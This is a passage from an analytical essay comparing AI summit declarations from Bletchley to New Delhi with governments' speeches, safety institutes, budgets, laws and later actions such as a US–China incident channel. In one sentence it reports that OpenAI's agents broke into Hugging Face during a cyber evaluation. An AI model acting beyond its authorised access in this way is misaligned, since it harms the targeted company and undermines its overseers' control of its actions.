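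The United States may also have signed because of what the declaration contains. Brookings reports that the American delegation used the summit to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, which it presented as a way for other countries to build "sovereign" AI. The declaration's call for wide adoption that respects national sovereignty suited that purpose. That Friday, the United States and India also issued a bilateral statement in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The US administration was courting India as a partner and a market, so it had good reason to support the summit regardless of the declaration's wording.

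The inference is therefore likely to be right about "governance" and plausible for "inclusive", but it has much less support for the other two words. It is also compatible with several of the rival explanations. India could have wanted many signatories, the United States above all, and still have preferred to write about access.

None of this explains why governments spoke less of risk. The word "risk" hardly appears in the Paris Statement, which the United States did not sign. The French hosts may have avoided the subject to get the United States to sign, but they kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title, so they were evidently not willing to do everything they could to get its signature.

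### More signatories or deeper agreement

Political scientists have long argued about whether an agreement must become weaker to attract more members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, supplied the usual definition of an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to scholars who were encouraged that states mostly keep their treaty obligations, and they argued that high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little of them.

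In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers applied this idea to membership. If a large and varied group founds an agreement, its least enthusiastic members limit what it can require. A small group of committed states can start with more demanding rules and admit other states as they become willing to accept those rules. The eventual agreement may then be deeper than if everyone had joined at the start.

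A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose that ten governments would each accept eight units of work on AI safety, twenty would accept four, and sixty would accept only one. If every member must do the same amount, the options are:

- ten members doing eight units each, a total of 80
- thirty members doing four units each, a total of 120
- ninety members doing one unit each, a total of 90

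The medium-sized agreement achieves the most in total. The widest agreement is the shallowest and achieves less, but the smallest and deepest agreement achieves the least, so depth alone is a poor goal.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that the trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. If each government can promise a different amount, the enthusiasts lose nothing when others join. In the example, all ninety could take part, and the total would be 220 units (80 + 80 + 60).

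The summit texts allow such differences. At Bletchley, governments repeatedly wrote "as appropriate", and in Paris the founders of the public interest platform took on work that other signatories did not. Under Gilligan's argument, India could have gathered 92 signatories and still let a smaller group promise more, so the number of signatories only partly excuses the weak commitments in New Delhi.

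The need to agree on one text is a better excuse for missing words than for weak commitments. Governments can each promise a different amount of work, but they all sign the same wording, so a declaration cannot include "governance" for the EU and omit it for the United States. Governments can attach separate statements, as Italy did in Brussels before the Paris summit, but most readers will never see them.

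The series also differs from the gradual expansion that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. When New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, it accepted the existing text. The 35 signatories that first joined the series in New Delhi did not have to accept the earlier texts, because India offered everyone a new one.

The five texts show no clear trade-off between the number of signatories and the rate of firm verbs (those that promise or announce action).

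| Text | Signatories | Firm verbs per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, leaders | 11 | 1.5 |
| Seoul, ministers | 28 | 5.1 |
| Bletchley | 29 | 3.5 |
| Paris | 60 | 2.5 |
| New Delhi | 92 | 2.2 |

From the ministers' statement downwards, more signatories always go with fewer firm verbs. The leaders' declaration breaks the pattern, with the smallest group and the lowest rate. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the texts on two measures, makes the problem plain. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones:

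ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. With all five texts, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0, meaning no relationship. Without the leaders' declaration, ρ is −1, a perfect trade-off, but with only four texts that order would arise by chance one time in 24.

A researcher could reasonably treat the leaders' declaration separately, since leaders often leave details to ministers. The same 11 signatories also stated in an annex that they intended to coordinate research on AI safety and develop an international network. Counting the annex would make this small group look more ambitious. But with so few cases, a researcher who chooses which texts to count after seeing the result can get almost any answer.

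The verbs are also a poor measure of depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A firm verb can introduce something that governments would have done anyway, and no declaration records what each government would have done otherwise.

Finally, the number of signatories rose across the four broader texts, but other things changed too. The two largest groups met after the Trump administration took office, under hosts that had chosen action and impact as their themes. Any of these changes could have weakened the text. Separating their effects would take more cases, ideally summits that grew without a change of host or American administration, which the series doesn't include.

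## Does the wording match what governments said and did elsewhere?

Speeches, institutes and laws also show what governments wanted, and they often differ from the declarations. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention risk or safety, but in the same week that governments endorsed it, India's prime minister asked AI companies for safety rules that outsiders could verify. In 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes but kept the institutes. The New Delhi text later left out safety too. The EU kept its law on the most capable models throughout.

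### What leaders said in New Delhi

Narendra Modi spoke twice on 19 February, the date on the declaration. In the opening address, PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he compared AI with nuclear power, which had shown both destructive force and positive uses. He said deepfakes were destabilising open societies, and asked for watermarks and authenticity labels on digital content, like nutrition labels on food. He also wanted AI to be safe for children and called for "robust oversight".

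He went further in the closed leaders' session, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*. He said AI platforms should take a "glass-box approach" so that people can see and verify their safety rules. He also cited the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. It is a popular illustration of what governments at Bletchley had called "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

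In his speech, Emmanuel Macron talked mostly about investment and independence from the largest technology powers (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). But he also asked for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse" and made protecting children from AI a priority of France's G7 presidency. In the headline of its report on the day, DW wrote that Modi and Macron "call for safety".

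The declaration contains nothing on deepfakes, labels, children, checks on companies' safety rules or human control of machines. The wording had been ready since 10 February, so the speeches could not have changed it. But they show that the host cared about these subjects even though the joint text left them out.

The word counts for the speeches are stranger. The table uses the same word families as before and adds *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the speech by the head of the American delegation. The text counted in each speech row is roughly twice as long as the declaration.

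| Speaker or text | Risk | Safety | Frontier | Inclusion | Governance | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modi, both speeches | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Macron | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Kratsios | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Macron's figures are minimums because the transcript has gaps and garbled passages. Modi's come from the official English texts.

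Kratsios used "risk" more often than Modi and Macron together, mainly to attack the idea. He criticised "risk-focused obsessions" and warned that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies and shut developing countries out. Modi never said "risk", though he described a machine that consumes the planet. Ranking the three by how often they used the word would make Kratsios look the most worried, because word counts measure how often a speaker raises a subject (salience), not what he thinks of it (position).

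Kratsios repeatedly used the word "adoption", which is also one of the most common words in the declaration. His speech and the declaration share other language, including references to national sovereignty and "policy frameworks" that serve the public interest. That fits the view that the text suited Washington. But Kratsios spoke after officials had settled the wording, so he could have been echoing a document his government was about to endorse.

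Kratsios also said that the meetings had moved from talking about safety to action and then impact, but that it was not clear to him that these changes were "much more than cosmetic". He was hardly a neutral judge, since he wanted governments to stop dwelling on danger altogether and complained that forums such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Still, his doubt suggests that he saw less change than the summits' new titles implied.

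Modi's speeches are also mixed evidence of caution. In the opening address he divided the world into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and said, "India does not see fear in AI." He also raised the paperclip problem that day, so a researcher could portray him as enthusiastic or worried depending on which remark they quoted.

In Paris a year earlier, leaders had sounded less concerned than their joint text, whereas in New Delhi they sounded more concerned than it. CSIS reported that Macron, Vice-President JD Vance and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, all stressed opportunity in Paris. When Macron described a European model for AI, he emphasised intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had underpinned the EU's approach since 2020, but the Paris Statement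 mentioned both human rights and safety. Because the leaders' tone and the wording changed in opposite directions between the two summits, the declarations cannot simply have recorded the leaders' mood.

Governments also kept using the word "frontier" outside the declaration, but its meaning changed. At Bletchley it referred to the AI that might pose the worst dangers, while by February 2026 it mostly referred to AI that governments wanted to own. In its press release on endorsing the New Delhi text, the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Grand Challenge to develop large European models, and a forum of experts to map the EU's work on frontier AI. Kratsios spoke of America's "frontier companies".

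### The statement India made with the United States

India and the United States published their own joint statement on 20 February, the summit's last day, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes the statement as an addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI and semiconductors.

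Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) prints a joint statement of just under 500 words, which the Indian and US governments wrote the day after Modi's remarks on paperclips. They say they want to leave "the paralysis of fear" behind and that "the failure to lead" in AI is a significant danger for the free world.

| | New Delhi Declaration | US–India statement |
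|---|---|---|
| Danger named | None | Failing to lead in AI |
| Regulation | "appropriate policy frameworks" | Regimes that "advance technological innovation" |
| Innovation, per 1,000 words | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Risk, per 1,000 words | 0 | 2.1 |
| Firm verbs, per 1,000 words | 2.2 | 8.2 |

The rates leave out the short titles of the three priorities. "Pledge" counts as a firm verb, though none of the five declarations uses it as a verb. The gap in innovation is suggestive but could be due to chance, since the binomial test gives a probability of 18 per cent. The figure for risk is higher than the rate in the Paris Statement, but it comes from one sentence that plays the danger down, which shows how small counts can mislead.

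The verbs are more informative. India and the United States "pledge" to adopt friendly regulation, "plan to" deepen cooperation on supply chains and "intend to" help companies invest in data centres. Most of this is too vague to check, but it is stronger than the declaration India had just endorsed in New Delhi, in which governments mainly took note of things. The research on broad and deep agreements would predict this difference, because two governments with similar interests can promise more than ninety governments can. The weak verbs in the New Delhi declaration are therefore a poor guide to how far India was willing to commit itself.

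Bilateral wording is limited as evidence, because a stronger partner may supply it. Another version of the text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which several governments signed, is on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It shares whole phrases with the Indian version, such as "from critical minerals and energy to compute and semiconductor manufacturing", but its tone is milder.

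| US–India statement | Version with several governments |
|---|---|
| "free enterprise" | "fair competition" |
| "desire to move beyond the paralysis of fear" | "desire to pursue an approach to AI" |
| "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" | "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" |

The governments evidently worked from a common template. India accepted, or perhaps preferred, the more combative phrases, while other partners got blander ones. Comparing the versions gives better evidence of what each government would accept than reading one alone, but it does not show who first proposed a phrase.

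### Institutes, money and binding rules

Speeches and statements are easy to make. Governments reveal more about their priorities when they spend money, hire staff or pass laws that bind companies, because those choices use up resources and create opponents. The table compares four signatories.

| Government | Body for testing or supervision | Binding rules for frontier models | Compared with the declarations |
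|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, November 2023; renamed AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Promised in July 2024, none passed | Name and lack of a law move with the wording, the institute's work against it |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, November 2023; renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Federal reporting duty from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Mostly with the wording |
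| EU | AI Office, early 2024 | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Against the wording |
| India | AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | None | Name against the wording, money with it |

Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit, building it from a taskforce with an initial £100 million. CSIS noted that the government renamed it days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This focus dropped some of the everyday harms in Bletchley's third paragraph but kept most of the severe ones in its fourth. It also makes Britain's stated objection that the Paris text neglected national security a little more believable.

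The UK's new Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

The American institute was always smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its name and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to Brookings, it still convenes an international network of safety institutes. Brookings also notes that in April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Two months earlier, in Paris, Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". The administration evidently still accepted safety as a standard for the AI its own agencies use,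 even though it rejected it as a theme for diplomacy.

American policy changed more sharply on binding rules. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal requirement between the Seoul and Paris summits. Most of the declarations' language on frontier risk disappeared over the same period. The states moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California does not sign summit declarations, so a comparison of national governments leaves out the strictest American rules.

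The EU kept its legal duties for the most capable AI models while endorsing a summit declaration that does not mention them, and its press release from New Delhi does not mention the AI Act either. The Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits. The Commission set up the AI Office to supervise them and planned in 2024 for more than 140 staff. The push for lighter regulation also affected EU law, since the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

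India's record is the most contradictory. Its government announced a safety institute eleven days before the Paris summit and kept "safety" in the name. Its budget tells a different story. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has about 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Its "Safe and Trusted AI" part received 20.46 crore:

20.46 ÷ 10,372 ≈ 0.2 per cent

Computing power received 44 per cent of the funding. In the leaders' session, Modi said India had 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, and would add 24,000 within six months. The declaration's emphasis on access matches India's spending very well, and better than Modi's remarks on safety do.

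India had already acted on one of his requests. Nine days before the speech, its electronics ministry had issued rules requiring online platforms to label AI-generated content, and they took effect on 20 February, the day the summit ended. Yet India left labels out of the declaration it was negotiating. It may have thought the subject too specific for ninety governments, or too likely to irritate some of them.

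The British and American renamings in 2025 moved from "safety" towards "security" or "standards", and the New Delhi heading changed from "Safe" to "Secure" early in 2026. The drafters may have been following a vocabulary that large governments had already adopted at home. With two renamings and one declaration as evidence, this explanation is only plausible. If it is correct, summit texts reflect changes of language late rather than introduce them.

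### What governments did after New Delhi

The EU, the United States and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

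The declaration gave no sign of either step. It referred to "appropriate policy frameworks" and "further international cooperation", but these phrases are broad enough to fit almost anything governments did next, including taking no action.

The two cases differ in how foreseeable they were. The date for the EU's fines had been in the AI Act since 2024, and reports from New Delhi, such as B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026), said that the law was coming into force in phases. Anyone could have looked up in February what the EU would do in August. The declaration failed as a guide here because it left out a decision the EU had already made.

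The incident channel is harder to judge because so much happened between February and September. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Governments could sincerely have given such dangers little priority in February and a great deal in September. If so, the declaration was accurate when they signed it but went out of date, and its wording could not have shown how they would react to unexpected events.

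Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, unlike the declaration, gave a small hint of the channel's form. He rejected global governance but hoped that national control of AI would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". That position is compatible with an arrangement between two governments, but not with a new international body. The speech could have helped a reader guess that the United States would cooperate bilaterally, but not that it would do so with China on incidents.

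The two governments also agreed to hold talks alongside the channel, but they used different names for them. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In New Delhi, by contrast, governments had agreed on a common text but committed to almost nothing.

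### Do summit promises predict action?

Researchers have studied this question for the G7 and G20 for more than thirty years. The Toronto groups whose definition of a commitment appears above give each member a score for each promise: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for none. They then turn the average into a percentage:

compliance = 100 × (average score + 1) ÷ 2

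If four G7 members comply fully with a promise, two partly and one not at all, the average score is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, which converts to 71 per cent compliance. Long-run average compliance is roughly 75 per cent for the G7 and about 70 per cent for the G20.

The older *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) examined the economic promises of the first 15 years of G7 summits and found a lower average score of 0.32, where 1 would be complete fulfilment. Part of the difference is presentation, since the Toronto formula would turn 0.32 into 66 per cent. Another part is what the researchers checked. Economic targets such as growth or inflation depend on more than a government's effort, whereas the Toronto groups mostly look for actions a government can decide on, such as passing a law or funding a programme.

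The formula gives a lot of credit for slow progress. If every member has only started work, the score is 50 per cent, which many readers would take to mean that governments had kept half their promises. The Toronto groups also score only some of each summit's commitments, usually the more important ones, so the average doesn't cover everything in a communiqué. Their researchers rely on public information, which favours governments that publicise what they do.

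A more basic objection is that high compliance may mean only that governments promised what they had already planned, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties. In Paris, for example, governments promised to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and eNCA reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the Assembly had confirmed 40 members. Brookings gives July 2026 as the date for the first global meeting. The Toronto method would give this promise a high score, but the promise only repeated the Global Digital Compact, and the United Nations would very probably have gone ahead even if nobody had met in Paris.

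The best remedy would be to compare signatories with non-signatories, but the General Assembly set up the panel for all its members, so no group of countries went without it. The comparison would be possible for other promises. For example, a researcher could check whether countries that signed at Bletchley or in Seoul were more likely to fund a safety institute than similar countries that did not sign. However, the governments most interested in AI safety were also the most likely to attend, so any difference might reflect that interest rather than the effect of signing.

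Compliance studies also begin with promises, so they miss actions that governments took without promising them. They would record the failure of the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, which was promised without visible action, but not the US–China incident channel, which was never promised. They would have nothing to score for New Delhi, because its text contains no commitment specific enough. A government that did nothing would therefore look the same as one that passed a strict law on frontier models.

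### What a better measure would combine

Each kind of evidence on governments' priorities has a different bias, which is the main reason for using several.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declarations | What every signatory could accept | The host's theme and other governments' objections |
| Speeches | What one government chose to stress | The audience, and the low cost of talking |
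| Budgets and staff | What a government will pay for | Differences in wealth, and labels that hide what the money does |
| Laws | What a government will impose on others | Long delays, and legislatures that disagree with ministers |
| Negotiating positions | What a government asked for or resisted | Secrecy, and opening demands made only to trade away |

Budgets need the most careful interpretation, because a large country can spend more on safety than a small one while giving it lower priority. The share of AI spending that goes to safety is a fairer measure than the total, as the Indian figures show. What the money buys also matters, because an institute can switch from testing models to writing standards without any change in its budget.

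Laws should be dated by when they were decided, not when they take effect. Otherwise the EU would appear to have become stricter in August 2026, although its legislators made that decision two years earlier. Leaving an inherited law in place is also a choice, but a weaker one than passing it.

Governments' negotiating positions would help most in interpreting the declarations, but they are the hardest evidence to obtain. The Council of the European Union marked its copy of the New Delhi draft as a paper for "a specific community of recipients", and even that copy doesn't show which delegation asked for which wording. Delegations' written comments would show this, and researchers can sometimes obtain them years later through freedom-of-information requests.

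Averaging the results into one score would be a mistake. India would get a high mark for Modi's remarks on safety rules, a low one for its budget and none for rules on frontier models. Its average would look like that of a government moderately interested in everything, and would hide the most useful finding, that India's leader raised dangers his government spent very little on. Separate results for each kind of evidence, with dates, would keep that visible. Where they conflict, evidence that required more commitment from a government should usually count for more, so a law or a budget outweighs a speech, and a government's own speech is better evidence about that government than a text it shares with 91 others.
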